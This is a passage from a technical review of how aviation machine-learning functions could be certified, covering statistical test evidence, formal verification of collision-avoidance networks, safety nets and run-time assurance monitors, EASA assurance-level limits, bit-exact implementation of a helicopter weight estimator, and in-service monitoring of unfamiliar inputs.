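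The MLEAP researchers compared three ways of doing this work and recommend combining them. Statistical tests suit most of the properties and are fairly easy to run, but they need a great deal of data and can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, give stronger results, but usually only for a small region around a particular input. Field trials and expert judgement are practical, but the researchers would consider relying on them only for less critical functions.

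None of these tests directly gives a probability of failure. If the network handles 9,900 of 10,000 foggy images, engineers know roughly how it performs in fog of that kind. To work out the risk, they also need to know how often pilots will meet such fog and whether the test images resemble it.

### Errors in successive images

The calculations above assume independent samples, but images from the same video are not independent. A camera that records ten images a second produces 600 in the last minute of an approach, so a million images may come from fewer than 1,700 approaches. If the network made no mistakes on them, treating the images as independent would give an upper limit on the error rate of 3 in a million. Treating each approach as one sample raises that limit to about 1.8 in 1,000.

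The truth may be somewhere between these figures, depending on how similar the errors within an approach are. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of samples as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With m = 600 and a correlation of only 0.1, a million images are worth about 16,400 independent ones. The applicant has to estimate the correlation from errors, which is difficult if the network has made very few.

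Correlated errors also make the software that processes the network's outputs less effective. Averaging the estimates from nine images reduces a random error of three pixels to one pixel. But if a road beside the runway shifts the estimate three pixels to the left in every image, the average is still three pixels off, and the steady display may make the pilot trust the estimate more.

### From model errors to system failures

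A safety assessment needs the probability that the system will fail dangerously, but machine-learning tests usually measure errors on single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive a requirement for the model from a safety target. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in no more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

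The network receives 12 images of each sign in the time available. Ordinary software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the system fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the probability that the system fails is

Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The target allows a value of p up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the system would fail about once in 20,000 operations. The network can thus miss the sign in one image out of ten while the system comfortably meets its target.

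Pai acknowledges that the misses are not really independent, because the 12 images show the same scene. The paper uses the assumption to set requirements, and insists that engineers verify them with realistic sequences. Three imaginary networks show why this matters:

| How the network fails | Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Misses occur independently | 10% | 0.005% |
| It misses 1% of signs in every image, and the remaining misses are independent | 10% | 1% |
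| It always misses the first five images, when the sign is far away, and finds the sign in the other seven | 42% | 0% |

The target is 0.02%. The first two networks have the same score on single images, but one meets the target easily and the other has a rate 50 times the target. The network with by far the worst single-image score never misses a sign. An applicant who reports only the proportion of images missed leaves out the most important information for the safety assessment.

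Pai also calculates how much test data the requirement calls for. To measure the miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, engineers need at least 26,393 independent samples. If they counted every image in a 12-image sequence as a sample, they would reach that number with only 2,200 encounters with signs, but the calculation would be invalid because images in the same sequence are not independent.

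The method covers missed signs but not false warnings, so Pai considers the requirements too optimistic. It also leaves robustness for later work. Pai suggests treating failures in unusual conditions as a sign that the ODD was inadequate, and dividing the permitted error between these failures and ordinary mistakes on new images. This would stop an applicant from reporting a low error rate on clear images while listing results on foggy images separately, where they don't affect the safety assessment.

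The applicant would need separate probabilities for losing the landing guidance and for the guidance misleading the pilot. A ten-pixel error in a runway corner can lead to either, depending on whether the software detects it.

EASA suggests a similar way to link test results to safety requirements. The applicant identifies how the constituent can fail, chooses measurements related to those failures, and adds a margin for the generalisation gap. The applicant then works out how the surrounding software changes the resulting probabilities. If the margin is too large to meet the target, the applicant can constrain the training further or change the system's design. EASA admits that connecting machine learning probabilities with safety analysis is still difficult and needs more research.

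### American research published in 2026

The FAA research report released in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, reaches much the same conclusion. It evaluates current verification methods and finds that engineers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in trained models. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project also assessed ways to limit the damage in flight when a model goes wrong, including run-time assurance, in which other software monitors the model and can take over. The report does not cover research done since the project ended in 2024.

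A second, more ambitious FAA-sponsored report came out in July. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE companies apply the Overarching Properties to an autonomous system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. They build the safety case from explicit premises and use it to identify risks and ways to reduce them. At DAL A, failure-free landings alone can't support those premises, because the applicant would need about 3 billion landings.

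## Proofs, back-up systems and limits on use

An applicant who can't record three billion landings can still prove some properties of a network mathematically, or design the system so that the network's errors do little harm. If neither is enough, the authority can restrict what the network is used for. Engineers have tried the first two options extensively on ACAS X, a family of systems that give pilots instructions for avoiding mid-air collisions.

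### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, which often raises false alarms. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds left and right turns.

The designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several new situations, each with a known probability. A computer used this model to score every possible advisory in every situation in advance. In flight, the system only has to look up the current situation in a table and issue the advisory with the highest score.

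The difficulty is the size of the table. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw version takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, and the system would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory. A recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 megabytes.

In 2016, Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with small neural networks trained to reproduce its scores. The networks fit easily, but as Werner and colleagues point out, this kind of compression loses information. In a few per cent of situations or fewer, a network gives different advice from the table. An authority can't judge from that percentage how serious the errors are. A network might advise a gentle left turn instead of a sharp one, or a turn towards the intruder.

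### Proving a property for every input in a region

A test checks one input, whereas formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a region. The three-unit network described earlier is small enough to verify by hand. It should give an aeroplane's distance from the centreline, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 4 × max(0, x − 5),

where x is the deviation to the right in metres. Suppose engineers want to prove that the display shows at least 1 metre whenever the aeroplane is between 1 and 4 metres to the right. They put the whole interval into the network instead of a single number, and work out the smallest and largest value that each unit can produce.

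- Unit 1 receives values from 1 to 4 and passes them on unchanged.
- Unit 2 receives values from −4 to −1, so it always produces zero.
- Unit 3 also receives values from −4 to −1 and always produces zero.

The output must therefore be between 1 and 4. This proves the property for every position in the interval, including those nobody tested.

Between 4 and 6 metres the calculation is less conclusive. Unit 3 now produces anything from 0 to 1, so the lowest possible output seems to be 4 − 4 × 1 = 0. But this combines unit 1's value at 4 metres with unit 3's value at 6 metres, and the aeroplane can't be in both places. The engineers can get tighter bounds by splitting the interval at 5 metres, where unit 3 starts to respond:

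| Deviation (metres) | Unit 1 | Unit 3 | Calculated bounds on output | Actual range of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 6 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 0 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 5 |

The output is at least 1 in both halves, so the property also holds from 4 to 6 metres. It does not hold from 5 to 8 metres. The output is zero at 6⅔ metres, and one counterexample is enough to refute the property.

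The engineers have now proved their property up to 6 metres without noticing the fault. At 6 metres the display shows 2, which is badly wrong but still "at least 1". To catch the fault, they would have to try to prove a stricter property, such as that the output is within half a metre of the true distance. Formal verification needs a precise statement of what the network should do, and many trained models lack one.

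The other difficulty is the amount of computation, because each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check. With 300 such units, there are at worst 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers avoid most of them by using bounds to show that many units are always on or always off in the region.

### What verifiers have shown about ACAS Xu

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks. They applied it to early ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden units, and checked ten properties. One was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks on which they checked it.

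Reluplex also found an input for which one network violated a required property. When the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed either to repeat that advice or to report that the conflict was over, but for this input it did neither. Reluplex ran out of time on another property.

Even a correct advisory doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because the system issues new advice about once a second and each manoeuvre changes the situation. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer studied the advice and the aircraft's movements together. Their method starts with a region of possible positions, works out which advisories the network could give there, and calculates every position the aircraft could reach next. If repeating these steps never leads to a collision, the starting region is safe, provided that the aircraft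 move as the model assumes. They obtained such proofs for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice.

In 2023, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared verification tools for collision avoidance and found none that was both complete and scalable. A complete tool always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Faster tools use looser bounds and sometimes return "unknown".

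Verifiers can now handle much larger networks, but the number of weights in a network is a poor measure of how much they can prove about it. By 2025, the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For the largest networks, the properties to be proved typically concern small changes to a single image. A proof about ACAS Xu can cover a wide range of distances and angles, because the network has only five inputs and engineers can use them to describe a dangerous encounter. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still considered the effort required for verification a serious obstacle. They noted that researchers had proved selected properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but not that the networks fully agree with the table.

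For the landing guidance, a verifier might prove that no brightness change of up to 2% in a particular image moves the network's estimate of the runway corners by more than a pixel. That would be good evidence of stability around that image, but it would not show that the network finds the runway in the next one, because nobody can write down numerical limits that include every picture of a runway and exclude everything else.

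### Storing the network's mistakes

Collision avoidance has an advantage over runway detection because the original table gives the required answer for every situation it contains. Engineers can compare the network with the whole table and store the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. The network and the stored corrections together are called a safety net. In flight, a checking module looks for the current situation among the corrections and issues the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise it uses the network.

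A poor network is therefore acceptable if there is room for its corrections. Designers need a small network that doesn't require too many corrections. Christensen and colleagues tested different network shapes and training methods on HCAS and VCAS. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Training them to reproduce only the winning advisory, instead of every score, also greatly reduced the number of corrections.

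In the table below, the first four rows and the last row are derived from the study's figures, and the other rows are its measurements. One MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Situations in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
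| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of winning advisories, one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both safety nets would fit on current hardware. They take less than a tenth of a millisecond per advisory on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one advisory a second.

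The researchers describe the sizes as large reductions from 4 gigabytes, but that figure is for a much larger system. HCAS and VCAS cover so few situations that a plain list of the right answers would use less memory than the safety net for either system. More efficient storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the plain list could also be compressed. The study therefore shows that the method can reproduce a table exactly, but not whether it saves memory at full scale.

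The full systems cover many more situations. HCAS assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from zero to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that a comparable table for the full ACAS Xu would contain about 1.2 billion situations in each part, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They warn against using their results to predict the size of a certified product.

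#### Between the points of the table

The guarantee of correct output applies only to the situations listed in the table. HCAS lists bearings 9 degrees apart, and real aircraft are nearly always somewhere in between. The safety net rounds each situation to the nearest one on the list, whereas the original system interpolates between scores. The two methods can give opposite advice:

| Bearing | Score for left | Score for right | Advice |
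|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (listed) | 10 | 9 | Left |
| 9° (listed) | 1 | 10 | Right |
| 3° (original system, interpolated) | 7 | 9⅓ | Right |
| 3° (safety net, rounded to 0°) | 10 | 9 | Left |

These scores are invented, but they show how a safety net can match the table at every listed point and still behave differently from the system it replaces. An applicant would have to show that the rounding is safe, perhaps by simulating encounters that fall between those points.

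An earlier design avoided this problem. In 2021, Damour and colleagues divided the possible situations into boxes and used formal verification to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each one. They stored the table's entries for any box where they couldn't prove agreement. A fast bound-propagation tool checked the boxes first, and slower solvers handled those it couldn't decide. This gives a stronger guarantee, but the team demonstrated it only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach, which still produced 304,000 boxes.

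#### What the authority would get

A safety net considerably changes the evidence an applicant can offer. The researchers trained and tested their networks on the same data, which would normally invalidate the result. Here it is reasonable because the data include every situation on the list, so the network does not have to generalise to others. The applicant can therefore report a generalisation gap of zero instead of the statistical bound that EASA asks for. Every network shape in the study would meet the relevant objectives equally well because the safety net's corrections remove all the remaining differences.

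This argument has two limits besides the rounding. The network could match the table even if the table were wrong, so the applicant still has to justify the model of encounters and the scores. The method also requires a complete list of correct answers, which would leave little need for a network in image recognition and which nobody has for camera images.

### Guarding a complex function with a simpler one

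Engineers may be able to recognise a dangerous output even when they can't list the correct ones. In a guarded architecture, a complex function performs the task while a simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is staying within safe limits. If it isn't, a switch transfers control to a simple backup.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, describes this pattern in F3269, which it first published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and later extended to aircraft systems in general. The standard calls it run-time assurance. It doesn't specify how to develop the complex function, which could be a neural network or any other software that is too complicated to assure in the usual way. It concentrates on the parts around it:

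- an input manager that checks the data before the other parts use them
- a safety monitor that detects when the system is about to leave its predefined limits
- one or more recovery functions that keep the aircraft safe or return it to a safe state
- a switch that selects between the complex function and the recovery functions

The applicant has to assure these parts to the level the hazard requires, because safety now depends on them. The monitor also has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose an aeroplane is drifting sideways at 2 metres per second and its wheels must stay within 15 metres of the centreline. If detecting the problem takes one second and stopping the drift takes another three, the aeroplane could move 8 metres in that time, so the monitor must respond by the time the deviation reaches 7 metres.

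EASA's 2024 concept paper includes a similar idea, called safety risk mitigation. EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability. Under objective SRM-01, an applicant first plans all the other work, then decides whether the remaining risk requires an extra layer of protection. Critical functions and systems with more authority are more likely to need one. Under SRM-02, the applicant provides that layer, for example by monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup. The applicant may also let the user turn the function off. EASA calls such a backup a "safety net" too, but it does not have to contain a table of corrections.

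EASA does not accept the extra layer as a substitute for work on the safety assessment, information security or ethics. The safety assessment must also cover the monitor and backup, and may require them to be independent of the AI/ML constituent.

The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), relies even more heavily on architecture. It considers the risks from missing low-level requirements hard to quantify, and says it cannot yet prescribe a way to resolve such problems "without architectural mitigation".

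### When the guard doesn't help

A guarded architecture works well for a drone that must stay inside a boundary, because the monitor needs only a position and a map, and the backup can turn the drone round or land it. The architecture suits many other functions less well.

**There may be no safe backup.** If the landing guidance fails at 200 feet, the pilot can usually climb away and try again, but not if the aeroplane has lost all engine power. Collision avoidance is a last resort, so a monitor that rejects a collision avoidance system's advice 15 seconds before a collision has to replace it with other advice. The backup might be a simpler rule, such as always climbing when the intruder is below, but simple rules will be wrong in some of the encounters that ACAS X was designed to handle.

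**The monitor may not detect the error.** A check against satellite navigation could detect a 50-metre error in the landing guidance. If the satellite position is accurate only to within 10 metres, the monitor can't reliably detect a 5-metre error. A more accurate monitor would need to locate the runway nearly as well as the network does, and engineers might have to use a second network for this, as the designers of the runway sign classifier did.

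**The network and the monitor may fail together.** Suppose the network gives misleading guidance on one approach in 10,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, misleading guidance reaches the pilot once in 10 million approaches. Now suppose 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a wrong runway position in a database they share. The rate rises to about one in 900,000, more than ten times as high. Improving the monitor's detection of the other errors would barely lower this rate.

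**False alarms can outnumber real ones.** If the monitor catches 99% of the network's errors but also rejects 1% of good guidance, then in a million approaches with 100 errors it would catch 99 errors and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real, so pilots might learn to ignore the alarms. If every alarm automatically broke off the approach, the monitor would cause thousands of unnecessary climbs, which use fuel and carry some risk. Engineers can loosen the monitor's limits to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more errors.

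The pattern can still be useful despite these problems. But a monitor that runs correctly adds nothing to safety if it never detects the relevant error, so an applicant has to support the pattern with numbers for detection, false alarms, recovery time and shared causes, and test the whole system, including the switch.

### How critical can the function be?

EASA limits the damage a trained model can do by restricting the development assurance level (DAL) of the functions it will accept. Its 2024 concept paper initially excludes supervised learning from levels A and B, and allows unsupervised learning only at level D. EASA cites missing methods for the hardest objectives and a lack of operational experience with its guidance. For unsupervised learning, it identifies generalisation bounds as a particular problem.

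The limit is stricter for air traffic software, which has its own scale, from SWAL 1 (the most critical) to SWAL 4. EASA's table of objectives puts SWAL 2 alongside DAL C, yet the paper excludes supervised learning from SWAL 2 and accepts it at DAL C. A model that advises controllers could therefore be ineligible at a level of rigour that EASA would accept for a model in a cockpit.

EASA also rules out reducing the assurance level of items inside an AI/ML constituent. This removes much of the appeal of a guarded architecture, because engineers often use independent backups to justify developing part of a system less rigorously. F3269 builds on the same idea. Under the concept paper, a good monitor can reduce the risk that remains after learning assurance, but the applicant can't use it to justify a lower assurance level for the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA similarly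 gave the network that recommends cruising altitudes no relief for being only one component of the software.

These rules would normally exclude a collision-avoidance network at first, even one whose every listed output matches the table. Christensen and colleagues designed their safety nets to satisfy EASA's objectives, but they also warn that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic. A function with that risk would normally be at level A, where EASA initially accepts no trained model. An applicant could argue that checking every listed output is exhaustive testing, which authorities have long accepted for simple equipment. EASA would still have to decide whether its limit should apply to a network with a finite list of inputs.

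#### What the newer drafts would change

The first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, keeps an initial limit on how critical AI functions can be. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety, so there is little reason to expect levels A and B to open to AI suddenly.

Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper may be more flexible. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a personal essay on Issue 3's opening chapters, EASA suggests giving credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could be lowered by one. A governance board at EASA would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

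This could bring some functions from B down to C and make them eligible, if the exclusion of A and B otherwise stayed in place. Suppose a network warns helicopter pilots about power lines they would otherwise miss, and its failure is classed as hazardous. The applicant could argue that the accidents it prevents outweigh those it might cause. Until now, safety assessments have counted only the harm from failures. The new approach would assess systems like this more fairly, but it depends on an estimate of accidents avoided, which is usually much less certain than the number of errors in a test.

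The essay doesn't establish whether the exclusion remains. EASA's announcement of the draft and its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators don't mention levels A or B either. Applicants would be unwise to plan a level B product around a consultation draft.

#### The view from industry

Manufacturers have largely accepted the limits for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call EASA's position "pragmatically conservative". They see it as reflecting the current consensus that machine learning must be proven before it is used for the most critical functions. The first issue of the industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, sets the same limit because the committee, which includes the authorities, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

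Their main worry is that companies will have to duplicate work to satisfy the FAA and EASA separately, at a cost that could keep useful systems off the market. They recommend joint pilot projects, wider acceptance of each authority's findings, and detailed interim guidance for common uses. Meanwhile, they advise companies to develop models in modules that can meet whichever authority's requirements are stricter.

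The ceiling restricts some of the hoped-for uses much more than others. A system that helps a helicopter crew search for casualties could probably stay at C or D, because the crew keeps searching and anyone the system misses is no worse off than without it. A system that automatically recalculates a safe flight path around obstacles is harder to keep under the ceiling if the crew can't see the obstacles for themselves.

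EASA plans to revisit its limits as experience grows. Experience at levels C and D can reveal common mistakes and improve the tools, but it can't directly demonstrate failure rates of one in a billion. GE's study of a level A runway alignment system suggests that some companies are already looking for another kind of safety argument. A safety net may provide one for functions with a complete list of correct answers, but a network that interprets camera images would still need a monitor that recognises dangerous errors and a backup that works when they occur.

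## Keeping behaviour consistent in flight and in service

Engineers usually train and test a network on powerful computers on the ground, then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. Most of an applicant's test results therefore come from the ground version. The applicant has to show that the aircraft's version computes the same thing within a stated tolerance, a property called semantic preservation. In service, somebody has to notice when the model meets conditions it wasn't designed for. After each later change, somebody also has to decide how much of the evidence to redo.

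### How a copy can give different answers

To convert a network, engineers first freeze it by turning its weights into constants and removing everything needed only for training. They translate the result into a format the aircraft's tools can read, and may rearrange the arithmetic to make it run faster. Programmers or a code generator then write the code.

Most differences come from rounding. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies an input of 4.56 by a weight of 1.23, subtracts 5.60 and adds 0.004. The exact answer is 0.0128, but the computer keeps only three significant digits:

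| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Round after every step | 5.61 − 5.60 + 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Add the small number first | 5.61 + 0.004 rounds to 5.61, then − 5.60 | 0.01 |
| Multiply and subtract in one step, then round | 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088, then + 0.004 | 0.0128 |
| Store the weight as 1.2 | 5.47 − 5.60 + 0.004 | −0.126 |

Many networks replace negative values with zero, so the last version would switch the unit off. The third method, a fused multiply-add, is the most accurate. Its result still counts as a discrepancy if the trained model rounded after every step, because the test results describe the trained model. Real processors usually keep more digits than this, but they carry out far more operations.

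EASA sorts these changes by their effect. Some alter the model's behaviour, such as pruning (removing parts of the network) or storing its numbers with much less precision. The applicant must assess these as part of training and verify the altered model. Changes that stay within the agreed tolerance can wait until implementation. The applicant sets that tolerance in advance, then repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model.

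### An exact description of the model

Programmers need a specification that doesn't depend on the training software. The draft industry standard, ED-324, calls it the machine learning model description. It lists the network's operations, how they connect and the value of every parameter. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail:

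- the mathematical formulas, with ideal numbers
- the number formats, including what happens when a result doesn't fit (a signed 8-bit integer stops at 127, so the description has to define 127 + 1)
- the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials
- how the processor carries out each operation, including fused steps and rounding rules

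Two versions that agree on all four levels give bit-for-bit identical outputs. That is hard to achieve when the training computer and the aircraft's computer have different processors.

ONNX, a widely used format for exchanging networks, more or less covers the first level. It specifies number formats but not what happens when a result is out of range. A working group is preparing a stricter profile for safety-related uses. Until that exists, an applicant who relies on ONNX has to define whatever the format leaves unspecified.

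With a complete description, programmers can trace each line of code to an exact operation, and reviewers can check that the operations happen in the right order. The weights still don't trace to any requirement.

### The helicopter weight estimator

Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have worked through this process with a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for weight, so the current figure is a cautious sum of the weights of the empty helicopter, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate figure could improve terrain warnings and help operators decide when to retire mechanical parts.

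The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads measurements in order and carries some information from each step to the next.

#### The 2025 version: a budget for differences

In 2025, Valot and colleagues allowed the two versions to differ slightly, provided that the aircraft's version would still meet its accuracy requirements. For the average error, the reasoning is simple:

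error of the aircraft's version ≤ error of the trained version + largest difference between them

The trained version had an average error of 0.053 on the model's output scale. The limit was 0.07, which allowed a difference of 0.017. The team repeated the calculation for seven other measures of accuracy. R², the share of the variation in true weight that the model accounts for, was the strictest and allowed a difference of only 0.008.

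They then ran 4,288 samples through versions with different number formats. The first row comes from an embedded processor, and the others come from a server that imitated each format.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
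| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit version was about 11,000 times closer than it needed to be.

The comparison doesn't require the true weights, so engineers could run it on far more inputs than they have labels for. For this reason, the team criticises EASA's objective for the converted model's performance, which relies on the test set. Even 4,288 samples don't establish the largest possible difference. If the samples are independent and none exceeds the tolerance, up to 0.07% of takeoffs could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. The team leaves a mathematical proof of the limit to future research.

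A faithful copy of a trained network also reproduces its mistakes. The original network's worst error was 0.55, about ten times its average error, and the copy on the aircraft would repeat it almost exactly.

#### The 2026 version: an exact match

The next version had to match bit for bit. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned network that reads 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. Each estimate uses 25 readings of each parameter, taken half a second apart, for a total of 350 numbers. The team assumed that the safety assessment would assign the function to Level C.

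The average error had to be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. On 2,110 test samples it was 1.9%, or 190 kg for a 10-tonne helicopter. The team then resampled the results 10,000 times to see how much they depended on the particular samples, and found an upper limit of 2% on the average error at 99% confidence. Both figures are averages, so anyone designing a warning system would also need to know how often an estimate is wrong by a tonne.

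A standard LSTM uses exponentials, which are slow to compute. The original design also included steps whose results could grow without limit and overflow the number format. The team replaced both with a clamp, which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. This changes the model, so engineers may have to train it further to recover its accuracy. With the clamp, the team could calculate the range of every intermediate result by passing intervals through the network, and prove that each result fits its number format.

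Eight of the nine tested combinations of processor, number format and compiler settings matched the trained model exactly. The ninth failed because the compiler had used fused multiply-adds. A stricter compiler setting, which disables them, restored the match. The 16-bit integer versions also matched, presumably against a trained model in the same format, since 16 bits can't hold every 32-bit value.

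The network had to produce each estimate in less than a millisecond. The team measured its speed on two avionics processors, at 900 and 300 MHz, and reported that timing was not a concern for this network. Its code runs the same loops whatever the input, so the model itself causes no variation in running time. The fastest version used 16-bit integers, but the team doubted that the extra speed justified the work of scaling every number correctly. For approval, the team would have to calculate the worst-case time for the complete software, with margins for memory delays and interference from other processor cores.

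### Where the conventional standards apply again

Once the description is fixed, EASA expects applicants to develop the software and airborne electronic hardware under the usual standards, DO-178C and DO-254 respectively. The helicopter team redrew the network in SCADE, a modelling tool with a qualified code generator, so they didn't have to test the generated code separately against its low-level requirements. They still had to review the SCADE model against the ONNX description.

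EASA considers its hardware guidance adequate for many chips, but not for graphics processors. Their parts can interfere with one another in complicated ways, and some process data in an order that isn't fixed.

Neural networks that process images often need an accelerator, a chip designed to do many multiplications. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) studied an open-source design that runs on a reconfigurable chip. Its original compiler transformed the network so many times that engineers couldn't easily trace an instruction back to the operation it came from. The team wrote a replacement compiler that works in separate steps and saves the result of each.

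For example, suppose the hardware handles matrices in 2-by-2 blocks. The compiler adds zeros to a 3-by-3 matrix to make it 4 by 4, cuts it into four blocks and converts them to binary. A reviewer can inspect every stage and confirm that the nine original numbers are still there. So far the team has compiled LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, and run it on simulators. The team also reports that Daedalean uses a similar accelerator for its own networks.

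### Monitoring in operation

An exact copy is reliable only in the conditions for which engineers tested the original. EASA therefore sets four objectives for monitoring:

- EXP-05: the system can check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06: it can check that its outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries.
- EXP-07: it can check that its confidence in those outputs is high enough.
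- EXP-08: the results of these checks are among the data recorded.

Crew procedures and back-up systems determine what happens after an alarm.

The weight estimator shows why EXP-06 can be difficult. Its last step forces every output between the empty weight and the maximum takeoff weight, so a check for that range would never fail. An overloaded helicopter would appear to be at or below its maximum weight. Comparing the output with the crew's own figure would be more useful. If the crew calculates 8.2 tonnes and the network estimates 9.6, at least one is badly wrong, although the comparison wouldn't show which.

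Distribution, the second part of EXP-05, concerns many flights together. Suppose the network's average error is 1.7% on takeoffs below 2,000 metres and 3.7% on higher ones. If 10% of the test takeoffs are high, the overall average is 1.9%. An operator in the mountains with 80% high takeoffs would see an average of 3.3%, which breaks the 3% requirement. This could happen even with every input within its permitted range and no change to the model.

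### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Range checks also miss strange combinations of readings on a single flight. If the permitted altitudes run from 0 to 6,000 metres, a faulty sensor that alternates between those limits every half second still passes, because each reading is within range. The helicopter team's domain check can include rules that combine parameters, such as rejecting a low value of one with a high value of another, but these rules catch only the combinations that somebody thought of. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead derives the operating conditions from data.

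A statistical detector can learn which values normally occur together. Suppose that helicopters using more power usually climb faster, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. Let x and y be a helicopter's power and rate of climb, each measured in standard deviations from its average. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

d² = (x² − 2 × 0.9 × xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²).

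For high power and a fast climb (x = 2, y = 2), d² is about 4. For high power and a slow climb (x = 2, y = −2), it is 80. If the data follow a normal distribution, only 1% of takeoffs have a d² above 9.2, so the detector would reject the second case. A range check that allowed three standard deviations either way would accept both.

But a heavily loaded helicopter can be expected to use high power and climb slowly, so the detector might withhold the estimate when the crew needs it most. Engineers would have to check whether the network performs badly on such takeoffs and, if it does, collect more data from them.

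Valot and colleagues leave the helicopter system's separate learned detector for unfamiliar inputs to later work. The detector uses unsupervised learning, which EASA would at first limit to Level D. A Level C estimator might therefore depend on a monitor that the applicant can't yet get approved at Level C.

No simple formula relates the pixels in a camera image, so researchers monitor the network's internal activity or its outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such monitors to vision-based landing. It cites detectors that track patterns of activity in the network and others that try to reconstruct the input. Valentin and colleagues call an image "out of model scope" if it fails their monitor's check of the network's internal features.

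That monitor's 96% score is for ranking a normal image above one without runway corners. In operation, it has to accept or reject each image, and the result depends on the threshold. If the scores of both kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, 96% corresponds to these rates:

| Normal images rejected | Images without runway corners caught |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 27% |

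The real curves may differ, so an applicant should report both rates at the threshold the aircraft will use. The authority also needs to know what share of the network's errors the monitor catches, because the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

### Recording for three purposes

Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA distinguishes three uses:

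| Use | Who does it | What the data must show |
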